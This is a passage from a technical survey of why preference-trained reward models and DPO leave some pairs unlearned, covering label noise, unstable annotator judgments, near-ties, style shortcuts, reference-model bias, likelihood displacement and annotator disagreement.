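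But the 34% figure overstates the case. If the labeller had a preference on 27% of the misordered pairs, as it did overall, it contradicted the human label on fewer than one in five of them. Its rule also puts helpfulness first, so it counts as disagreeing when a human prefers an unhelpful but harmless reply to a helpful but harmful one, even though a harmlessness label should record exactly that choice. Two smaller open models answered the same questions about 1% of the data and agreed with GPT-4 Turbo less on helpfulness than on harmlessness.

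Gao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the Argilla pairs from easy to difficult, and its win rate fell once training reached the difficult ones. To test whether wrong labels caused the drop, they flipped the labels of the hardest 40%. This should have prevented the drop if most of those labels were wrong, but the drop remained. They conclude that label noise is not the main cause.

This test can rule out only the claim that most of the hardest labels are wrong. If 30% of them were wrong, flipping all of the hardest labels would correct that 30% but corrupt the other 70%, so the data would get worse even though errors were common. The test also used a carefully curated dataset, where errors should be rarer than usual.

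A more selective version on UltraFeedback flipped only the labels that a separate reward model, ArmoRM, marked as wrong. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, this raised the length-adjusted win rate from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3-8B. Such small gains suggest that either the labels had few harmful errors or ArmoRM was bad at finding them.

On HH-RLHF, by contrast, Wang and colleagues improved their reward models by flipping the labels in the tenths of the data with the lowest margins. Label errors therefore seem to matter much more in some datasets than in others.

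Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated error rates with Cleanlab, a software tool that flags examples whose labels conflict with a model's predictions:

| Dataset | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 39.0% |
| SHP, which draws on votes on Reddit | 47.8% |

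These figures are poor evidence on why models fail, because the tool already treats a conflict between model and label as a sign of error. The figure for HH-RLHF is probably inflated too. The researchers counted 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of pairs, so they evidently treated each response as a separate example. But the chosen response in a pair may still be bad, and a model that correctly rates it as bad has not found a labelling error. The datasets with low figures come with ratings of individual responses, which suit this method much better.

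### Judgments without a real preference

Asking annotators whether they stand by their choices may miss many label errors. For *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers had 50 online annotators compare pairs of responses and secretly swapped each annotator's choice in four trials. Of the 50, 39 noticed none of their swaps. Some annotators gave reasons for preferring the response they had rejected. Annotators should therefore judge a pair again without any sign of their first answer.

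An annotator who fails to notice a swap may still have had a preference. Some of these annotators gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have lost track of which response was which. Repeated judgments of the same material are a better test of whether an annotator has a preference.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared the same annotator's ratings of very similar items in two datasets. People rated chatbot responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings differed by 15 points or more, which the researchers counted as inconsistent, in 20% of the comparisons in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms.

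The researchers then examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same person had rated an identical prompt and response inconsistently. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers that people give without having an opinion. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as preferences that annotators had constructed on the spot. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. These counts cover only inconsistent ratings, and the classification depends on the researchers' own reading of the content.

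Judgments of harm were unstable too. When PluriHarms annotators rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings were more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated content 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive. But this pattern may be partly arithmetic, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

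Having annotators judge the same pair again doesn't reveal every problem with a label. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" will be consistent but will measure something other than what the developer intended. The main preference datasets lack repeated judgments, so nobody knows how many of their labels would change if the annotators chose again. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two concrete responses is often easier than judging abstract values, so those choices may be more stable. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

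### Near-ties

The two responses in an HH-RLHF pair are often hard to tell apart. Revel and colleagues report that the reward model scored the two responses very similarly in most pairs, and that they often could not distinguish the responses when reading them. They take it as further evidence that the labeller was indifferent on 73% of pairs. That figure probably overstates the share of near-ties, because the labeller answered only yes or no about helpfulness and harmlessness, so two responses that are both helpful and harmless tie even if one is much better written or more accurate.

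Some near-tied pairs stay unlearned even when training works properly. When a pair's label comes from a single vote, and that vote went to the slightly less popular response, a well-fitted model ranks the two responses opposite to the label. More training could make the model match these labels only by memorising them.

This explanation fits especially well for the 8% of pairs that became misordered. The labeller agreed with the human label on 47% of them, which is close to chance, and a small change in two similar scores is enough to reverse their order. The explanation fits less well for the pairs that stayed misordered. Random labels would give about 50% agreement there too, but the rate was 34%. Selection could account for some of the gap, because selecting pairs that the model orders against the human label also selects pairs in which the response the human didn't prefer is slightly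 better.

The size of the margin also helps show what is wrong with a pair. The model's margins should stay near zero when labels are nearly random and become strongly negative when labels are clearly wrong. HH-RLHF seems to contain both kinds of label. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with only about half of the labels whose margins were near zero and rejected most of those with the lowest margins.

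Neither response length nor the gap between the two responses' scores reliably predicts how difficult a pair is, so a pair with similar scores is not always difficult. Gao and colleagues divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult by validation loss and compared their score gaps, using both GPT-4's ratings and ArmoRM's. Difficult pairs tended to have longer responses and more negative gaps, but the three groups overlapped heavily.

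How close a pair's ratings are does seem to matter on average. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) sorted UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by the gap between their ratings and trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The pairs with small gaps led to slower learning, less separation between scores and lower win rates. The two results are compatible, since a small gap can slow learning across a large group without identifying which individual pairs a model will get wrong.

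A model can also rate two responses as close when they differ in an important way. One dataset in *CAMEL* pairs working code with a deliberately altered version, so the labels should be correct. Even there, Qwen3-14B's accuracy dropped as its confidence fell. Those errors are unlikely to come from noisy labels and more plausibly reflect the model's limits.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that tends to appear in the chosen response in the training data but isn't what the developer wants to reward. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, give length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as examples. A model that relies on a shortcut does well on most pairs but fails when the worse response has more of the feature.

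RM-Bench, a test for reward models, shows this by varying the style of right and wrong answers. In its easy comparisons, the right answer has the more attractive style, and in its hard ones, the wrong answer does. Twelve existing reward models listed by Ye and colleagues scored 80% to 91% on the easy comparisons but 34% to 53% on the hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models have the same weakness. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models in the standard way from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. These scored over 90% on the easy comparisons but 41.3% and 49.8% on the hard ones.

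To check whether a pair depends on a shortcut, Liu and colleagues edit the chosen response with simple rules that neutralise features such as formatting, wordiness and tone while keeping the main content. They measure how far the reward margin moves and whether the ranking of the two responses flips. During training, they give less weight to pairs that the edits affect strongly. This raised accuracy on the hard comparisons to 50.0% for the 4B model and 54.4% for the 8B model, and left accuracy on the easy ones about the same.

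The improvement is good evidence that shortcuts cause some of the errors. But the better of the two models still got nearly half of the hard comparisons wrong, so either the method left much of the reliance on style, or it revealed that the models assess content poorly. Ye and colleagues' own method reduced the correlation of scores with length, tone and sycophancy to almost zero, but their model scored 46.9% on the hard comparisons. An existing reward model of the same size, trained on different data, scored 46.6%.

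Shortcuts also seem to have a smaller effect on HH-RLHF. Revel and colleagues had a language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only changes in positive tone had a significant effect. The odds that a correctly ordered pair became misordered rose by 13% when the chosen response became less positive and by 12% when the rejected response became more positive. Effects of this size can't explain why the model misorders a quarter of the dataset.

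Reliance on a shortcut may result from unlearned pairs as well as cause them. *A Long Way to Go* suggests that reward models fall back on length because they can't find clear features in most of their training pairs. The preference for length was strongest on the dataset where the pairs clustered most tightly around a margin of zero. A reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data didn't favour longer responses but still ordered only 68% of held-out pairs correctly, so its errors must have had another cause.

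Annotators take shortcuts too, which complicates the test. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) prompted language models to write assertively or hesitantly, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks of about 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive responses and rated those responses as better overall, with a correlation of 0.68. A model that learns from such labels to reward confidence is accurately reproducing the annotators' choices. If editing a response's tone changes the model's ranking, it might also have changed the annotator's choice, so researchers would need to show the edited pair to both.

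### Model size

Gao and colleagues argue that the most difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. They first ruled out two technical explanations for the drop in Mistral-7B's win rate. They mixed randomly chosen pairs into every batch, in case the sudden move from easy to difficult pairs had made the model forget what it had learned. They also tried higher and lower learning rates, in case the original rate was wrong. Neither change prevented the drop.

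They then trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla pairs, again from easy to difficult, and fitted a curve to the win rate to find where it peaked. The 3B model did best after the easiest 64% of the data, the 7B model after 71% and the 14B model after 81%. Pairs that were easy for a smaller model were mostly easy for the larger ones, so larger models seem to get further through the same order of difficulty.

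The experiment shows that larger models benefit from more of the data, but it doesn't directly show that they learn the pairs that smaller models fail to learn. The researchers used ArmoRM to judge the quality of the models' answers, but didn't test whether the 14B model ordered particular difficult pairs correctly. Larger models' win rates would also peak later if those models were simply less affected by bad labels. All three models also come from one family and were trained on one small dataset.

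Making a reward model larger probably helps more when a pair has a clear right answer than when its label is noisy. On the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the better answer doesn't depend on an annotator's taste, the standard Qwen3-8B reward model beat the 4B one by 8.5 points. On Anthropic's noisier helpfulness data, Meta's much larger reward model did only slightly better than Cui and colleagues' model.

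As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the size experiment on models above 14B. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) cites the finding that overly difficult pairs can hinder training, but only as background to its own study of difficult prompts. Today's leading models are far more capable than any that Gao and colleagues tested. If the trend continues, fewer pairs will be too difficult for such models, and label errors, near-ties and disagreements between annotators will make up a larger share of the pairs they fail to learn.

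## Why preference optimization leaves some rankings wrong

Bad labels, near-ties and weak models can leave preference pairs unlearned under any training method, but DPO adds another cause. It can leave a model giving the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, even when the pair is correctly labelled, the model could learn it and the loss is falling. Chen and colleagues traced this problem to the reference model in 2024. The models they tested are now old, but their main result concerns the loss function, so it holds for any model trained with DPO. Later papers disagree about how much the result explains and how to fix the problem.

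### How far the loss has to fall

Let c measure how strongly the reference model favours the rejected response:

c = log[ p₀(rejected) / p₀(chosen) ]

If c is positive, the reference model has the pair in the wrong order. Rearranging the DPO loss separates c from the ratio that decides the trained model's ranking:

loss = −log sigmoid( β × ( log[ p(chosen) / p(rejected) ] + c ) )

The trained model ranks the pair correctly when log[ p(chosen) / p(rejected) ] is at least zero. The loss falls as this log-ratio rises, so the ranking is correct exactly when

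loss ≤ −log sigmoid(βc)

This is Chen and colleagues' Theorem 4.1. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. With β at 0.1, the theorem gives these thresholds:

| c | Highest loss at which the ranking is correct | Strength of the push at that loss |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

Pair A, from the earlier example of scores and probabilities, has a c of 10. Its loss fell to 0.47, but not to the 0.313 needed for the right order. Pair B has a c of −10, so it keeps the right order even though its loss rose to 0.85.

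A c of 10 means that the reference model makes the rejected response about 22,000 times as probable as the chosen one. Small differences between tokens, the word pieces that a model generates one at a time, can produce a ratio this large because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If both responses are 100 tokens long and each token of the rejected one is about 10% more probable, c is close to 10. Length can have a larger effect. If the chosen response has 50 extra tokens with an average log-probability of −1, they add 50 to c.

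The hardest pairs that Chen and colleagues list from HH-RLHF are much longer than the easy ones, which tend to have a chosen response that is clearly better. The difference in length is partly a result of how the researchers selected the hard pairs. They used c, which can be larger when responses are long, so the difference doesn't show that models are bad at judging long answers.

A similar result provably holds for IPO, a variant of DPO that trains the model toward a fixed gap over the reference model. If c is larger than that gap, the model ranks any pair with zero loss in the wrong order.

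### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of more than a dozen open models on 1,000 examples sampled from each of six datasets. Most preference-trained models scored below 60% on the common datasets. On held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, all the models scored between 45% and 47%, or between 49% and 53% after a correction for length. Accuracy was much higher on one synthetic dataset, reaching 80% without the correction.

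Preference training seems to have made little difference to these scores. Zephyr 7B scored 46.2% on the held-out HH-RLHF pairs before DPO and 46.5% after it, and Tulu 2 7B went from 46.7% to 46.1%. But the researchers often did not know which datasets a model had trained on, so these results cannot show that DPO failed on its own training data.

To test that directly, they trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, three times each, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. Pythia had corrected fewer than 10% of its wrongly ranked pairs by the time training would normally stop. The loss fell and the reward margin grew even on pairs that stayed in the wrong order, as the theorem allows. Most of the pairs that ended up in the right order had started that way. The other two models also rarely flipped a ranking. HH-RLHF is noisy, though, so some of the pairs that never flipped are probably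 mislabeled.

Correcting more rankings would not necessarily have made the models better. Chen and colleagues found that late in training, ranking accuracy can rise while the win rate falls.

### Rankings that perfect training would also leave wrong

Some pairs would stay in the wrong order even if training worked perfectly. Suppose that a share α of annotators prefer the chosen response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, perfect optimisation of either DPO or RLHF gives

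log[ p(chosen) / p(rejected) ] = (1/β) × log[ α / (1 − α) ] − c

If three-quarters of annotators prefer the chosen response and β is 0.1, the first term is 11. Perfect training would then correct a pair with a c of 10 but not one with a c of 50. If β is 0.01, the term is 110 and it would correct both pairs. If β is 1, the term is 1.1 and it would correct neither.

Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate an idealized ranking accuracy for four models on AlpacaFarm's validation set, which has four human votes per pair. They took the median result across five values of β from 0.01 to 10. The idealized accuracy was 93% to 99%, while the models' actual accuracy was 40% to 42%. With the correction for length, the idealized figures were 73% to 98% and the actual ones 53% or 54%. The gap ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points, depending on the model and whether the correction was applied.

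The larger gaps are probably overstated. When all four annotators agreed, the researchers set α at about 0.999. With a β of 0.1, perfect training can then overcome a c of up to 69. But four votes are too few to distinguish near-unanimous agreement from 90% agreement in a larger group, and at 90% the limit is 22.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only under the same condition, that RLHF's best possible model ranks every pair correctly. This condition fails when c is too large. They accept a wrong ranking under RLHF as the right trade-off between reward and staying near the reference model, but treat it as a defect in DPO. That distinction is doubtful, because Chen and colleagues' derivation gives both methods the same optimum when training uses the true share of annotators who prefer each response.

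Yang and colleagues make a stronger case about training before it reaches the optimum, when DPO's loss can keep falling while a pair stays in the wrong order. To fix this, they subtract an extra margin inside the loss, so the model has to shift further toward the preferred response before the pair's loss becomes small. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 28.9% under DPO to 32.6%.

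Lowering β is a simpler remedy. For a related training objective, *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) proves that a small enough β can overcome any finite bias in the reference model. But a lower β lets the model drift further from its starting point.

### Which pairs get the strongest push

DPO pushes hardest on pairs whose scores are in the wrong order, regardless of the order of their probabilities. All scores are zero at the start, so every pair begins with a push of 0.5, however badly the reference model ranks it. The push then fades as the reward margin grows, even if the ranking is still wrong. By the time a pair with a c of 50 is about to flip, its push is about one seventy-fifth of its initial size.

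Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this "premature satisfaction". Their method, HyPO, replaces c with zero whenever c is positive, which keeps the push above 0.5 until the ranking is correct. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with each method. The DPO model ranked 55.9% of the evaluation pairs correctly, and the HyPO model ranked 60.4% correctly. The HyPO model's answers also beat the DPO model's in 55.9% of direct comparisons. But the HyPO model still ranked about 40% of the pairs incorrectly, so the fading push explains only a small part of the problem.

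Chen and colleagues suggest using a stronger reference model or updating it in stages, which should reduce c. But a stronger reference model seems to have limited benefit, since Yuan and colleagues found that even a model already trained with SimPO misranked about 45% of UltraFeedback's training pairs.

In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) respond to Chen and colleagues' results in the opposite way. Since DPO rarely fixes misranked pairs, they give less weight to pairs whose labels have a low predicted probability. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised the length-adjusted win rate from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral-7B and from 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Giving such pairs more weight did worse than ordinary DPO, but the comparison was uneven because that version used a much stronger adjustment.

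HyPO and FocalPO select pairs by different criteria, so they are less opposed than they look. HyPO strengthens the push on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly by probability, while FocalPO weakens it on pairs whose scores are in the wrong order. When the scores are in the wrong order, training has moved the pair against its own label, as one would expect if the label conflicts with the rest of the data. FocalPO may therefore work partly by reducing the effect of bad labels. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO could amplify label noise when the reference model's ranking is correct and the label is wrong, so DPO's fading push may help somewhat in a dataset as noisy as HH-RLHF.

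The mix of comparisons in the data can also reverse a ranking. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has one adjustable parameter, and raising it makes the first response more probable and the second less probable. When 50 of the 60 comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises the parameter to fit them, and the second response, which is the best, ends up ranked last. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO improves the average reward. Real models are far more flexible, so the example shows that common comparisons can override rare ones, but not how often this happens.

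### Why both responses can become less probable

DPO often makes both the chosen and the rejected response less probable. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) explains where the lost probability goes.

At each position in a text, the model gives every possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. An update that makes the rejected token less probable lowers that token's raw score. It also raises the raw score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable token gains the most. In an invented example with four tokens, one large step of this kind has the following effect:

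| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Model's favourite | 0.80 | 0.893 |
| Chosen | 0.10 | 0.055 |
| Another token | 0.09 | 0.049 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The chosen token loses almost half its probability, yet it goes from 10 times as probable as the rejected token to about 30 times as probable. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. The effect is stronger when the rejected token is already improbable, which is common when the training responses come from people or other models.

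The example leaves out DPO's upward push on the chosen response. If the two tokens competed at the same position and the model could adjust their raw scores freely, that push would more than make up for the lost probability. In full responses, the upward and downward pushes mostly act at different positions, after the texts have diverged, and they affect each other through the model's shared parameters. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the chosen response becomes less probable.

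Ren and Sutherland tested DPO on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. During training, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and reworded versions of both all became less probable. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the model's most probable token, summed over the positions in the chosen response, rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. The probability was therefore going to tokens that were already the most probable.

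One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are less improbable when DPO begins. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the standard version 69% of the time, and Claude 60% of the time.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen response's probability. They show that it can happen with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" became more probable.

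They trace the problem to similarity between the model's representations of the two responses. Each update follows the difference between these representations. When the two are similar, what they share largely cancels out, and the remaining difference can point towards a response with the opposite meaning. In the same way, training on pairs of refusals can make a model refuse less often.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for DPO and related methods. But researchers disagree about whether lowering the probability of rejected responses is itself the mistake. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, attributes the problem to poorly controlled updates from rejected responses that are already easy to tell apart. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that lowering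 a rejected response's probability does harm only once the response is very improbable, and weakens the updates that lower it at that point. In a toy example in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), ordinary DPO drives the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses to zero, and adding a term that rewards the chosen response's probability prevents this.

A fall in the chosen response's probability isn't always bad. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) notes that one cannot tell whether the fall is bad without knowing how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. If both responses are poor, a good model should produce both less often.

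### Reward models and on-policy reinforcement learning

A separate reward model has no reference model, so there is no c to overcome. Its push on a pair stays above 0.5 while the pair is in the wrong order. Its scores also don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the squeezing effect cannot occur. Theorem 4.1 therefore can't explain why reward models misorder about a quarter of HH-RLHF. Those mistakes must come from other causes, such as label errors, near-ties and shortcuts. Studies that count unlearned pairs by scores find partly different pairs from studies that count them by probabilities.

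In RLHF, the language model trains on-policy, meaning that it learns from answers it has just generated rather than from the labelled pairs. Theorem 4.1 describes the DPO loss, so it doesn't apply to this stage. But the formula for perfect training does, because RLHF also penalises the model for moving away from the reference model. Even with a perfect reward model, RLHF could therefore leave some pairs in the wrong order. Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, which went through RLHF, both scored 40% on AlpacaFarm, about the same as the two DPO models at 42%.

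The squeezing effect should be weaker in on-policy training, because a model rarely generates responses to which it assigns very low probability. Ren and Sutherland suggest this as one reason DPO often works better with responses from the model being trained. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends their analysis to GRPO, an on-policy reinforcement learning method that generates new responses at every step.

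DPO can fail even when it trains on the model's own responses. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs a case in which DPO trains on two responses from the original model and its objective improves, but the model ends up producing a third response that is far worse than either. The third response never appears in the data, so the loss doesn't penalize it. On-policy reinforcement learning would generate such a response and score it once it became common. How probabilities shift in on-policy training is less clear because, according to *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), researchers have only recently begun to study it.

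## What training does when annotators disagree

Models fail to learn some judgments even when every label is sincere, the model is large enough and no reference model interferes. If two annotators prefer opposite responses to the same prompt, no pair of scores can match both labels. The Bradley-Terry model determines the best compromise.

### The best fit to a split vote

Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and that a dataset contains many comparisons like this one, with a single vote for each. If the reward model gives A a probability of p, then

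average loss = −0.7 ln(p) − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

When 70% of labels favour response A over response B, the average loss is lowest if the model's predicted probability p that A is preferred is 0.7, which requires a reward margin of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Each label for A then has a loss of 0.36 and each label for B a loss of 1.20, giving an average of 0.61. Further training can lower this average only by memorising individual votes.

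At this margin, each vote for A pushes on the model with a strength of 0.3 and each vote for B with a strength of 0.7. There are seven votes for A to every three for B, so the pushes cancel out. The votes for B keep the margin from growing further, but each one counts as unlearned, and reward accuracy on such pairs can't exceed 70%.

| Share preferring A | Best margin | Average loss | Loss on a majority label | Loss on a minority label |
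|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The smaller the minority, the higher the loss on each of its labels, so a filter that discards the labels with the highest loss removes the smallest minorities first. In the 70/30 case, discarding the 30% of labels with the highest loss would remove every vote for B and leave data that looks unanimous. On a pair where 99% of people prefer A, a vote for B has a loss of 4.61 whether the annotator clicked the wrong button or holds a rare view.

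The loss on real data has a similar floor. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) reports on a competition to predict how annotators' votes would split. In one of its datasets, five people had judged whether each of about 10,750 tweets was offensive. The best teams had an average loss of 0.472 on this dataset. The annotators split three to two on almost 30% of the tweets and four to one on almost another 30%, so even predicting every split perfectly would have given an average loss of about 0.34.

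### Keeping only the majority vote

Developers who collect several votes per pair usually train only on the majority's choice. With a very large panel of annotators, every pair on which 70% prefer response A would be labelled A, and the loss could fall towards zero as the model's margin in favour of A grew. The model would then have no such pairs left unlearned, but only because the minority judgments had been dropped from the data. A low count of unlearned pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model reflects the majority's preferences and no evidence that it reflects the minority's.

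Real panels are small. Three annotators drawn at random from a population split 70/30 produce a majority for A 78% of the time, and five do so 84% of the time. The best margin rises from 0.85 with single votes to 1.29 with panels of three and 1.64 with panels of five. Majority voting thus exaggerates the preference for A but still produces some labels for B, when most of a panel happens to come from the 30% who prefer B. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes the same problem in hate-speech data. Two posts containing the same phrase can get opposite majority labels because different people judged them, and the model has to treat the inconsistency as noise.

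The alternative is to train on a soft label, which is the share of annotators who chose each option. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when annotators systematically disagree, this share is a far better estimate of the true probability than any single vote. Training on individual votes has the same target on average, as *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) shows for a method that draws one vote per example at the start of each epoch. With only a few votes, the share is a rough estimate; a three-to-one vote is weak evidence that the true share is 75%. On a set of images, individual votes worked better than soft labels when each image had only a few votes, and equally well when the full distribution was available.

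Soft labels solve only part of the problem. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin between the two responses' scores. A margin of zero could mean that all annotators find the responses equally good, or that half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B.

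### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues studied individual votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to find out how often people disagree over preference pairs, and why. MultiPref's annotators said whether their preferred response was slightly or significantly better. For HelpSteer2, the researchers treated a one-point gap between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was significant.

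By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 are diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. The original HelpSteer2 release excluded samples with high disagreement, so training on that version did not include the most contested pairs.

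A split vote doesn't prove that people hold opposing preferences. If four annotators always agreed in principle but each chose the wrong response by accident one time in ten, about 34% of pairs would still have a split vote. The causes therefore matter more than the totals. Zhang and colleagues read random samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories:

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
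|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
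| Errors | Factual mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The rows within the refusals class probably overlap too, because safety and capabilities are reasons for refusing, while the other two rows describe which kinds of response the annotators compared. Refusals caused far more disagreement in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

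Many of the disagreements are mundane. One person asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Another prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input, and both are reasonable readings of the prompt.

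Errors played a part in only 14% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes, not annotators' mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader can find a plausible reason for a split that was accidental. Three of the researchers independently categorised 50 further pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some splits probably also come from unsettled preferences, since Ghafouri and colleagues often found people contradicting their own earlier ratings. Still, treating every dissenting vote as noise is hard to defend when there is a sensible reason to dissent in so many of the pairs.

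### Reward models on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset, once with majority labels and once with every vote as a separate example, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. The models trained on every vote had about as large a margin between the two responses on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, although the margin should ideally be smaller on contested pairs.

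One of the models learned to predict HelpSteer2's scores directly from majority labels. Its scores for the two responses in a pair differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on the better response, and by 0.86 when most annotators called the pair a tie. When some annotators significantly preferred one response and others the other, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreed pairs than to the gap for ties.

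Training on every vote made the Bradley-Terry models less certain in general, including on pairs where annotators agreed. On those pairs, the average probability that the model gave to the response it scored higher fell from 0.79 to 0.67 in MultiPref and from 0.75 to 0.72 in HelpSteer2. This may be because a reward model has to predict from the text alone which pairs will divide people, and 10,000 pairs may be too few to learn that.

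Language models acting as judges have the same weakness. With a standard judging prompt, the judge picked a winner on 74% of MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%. A model that gives the answer a minority prefers can therefore lose these comparisons even when a tie would better describe the human votes.

### Giving each response a range of scores

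A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In the simplest version, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the scores of the two responses are independent,

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues also use ties and the strength of each preference. In their model, a difference of less than 0.5 between the two scores means a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 means a slight preference, and anything larger means a significant one. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares of these verdicts match the annotators' votes. It also allows for the tendency of similar responses to get similar scores from the same person.

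Suppose the average difference between the scores is zero. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of annotators will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts 13% ties and 31% significant preferences in each direction. A Bradley-Terry model would give a margin of zero in both cases.

The researchers used AUROC to test whether the models can find contested pairs. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with significant preferences in both directions gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5. For Bradley-Terry models, they treated a smaller margin as a sign of disagreement.

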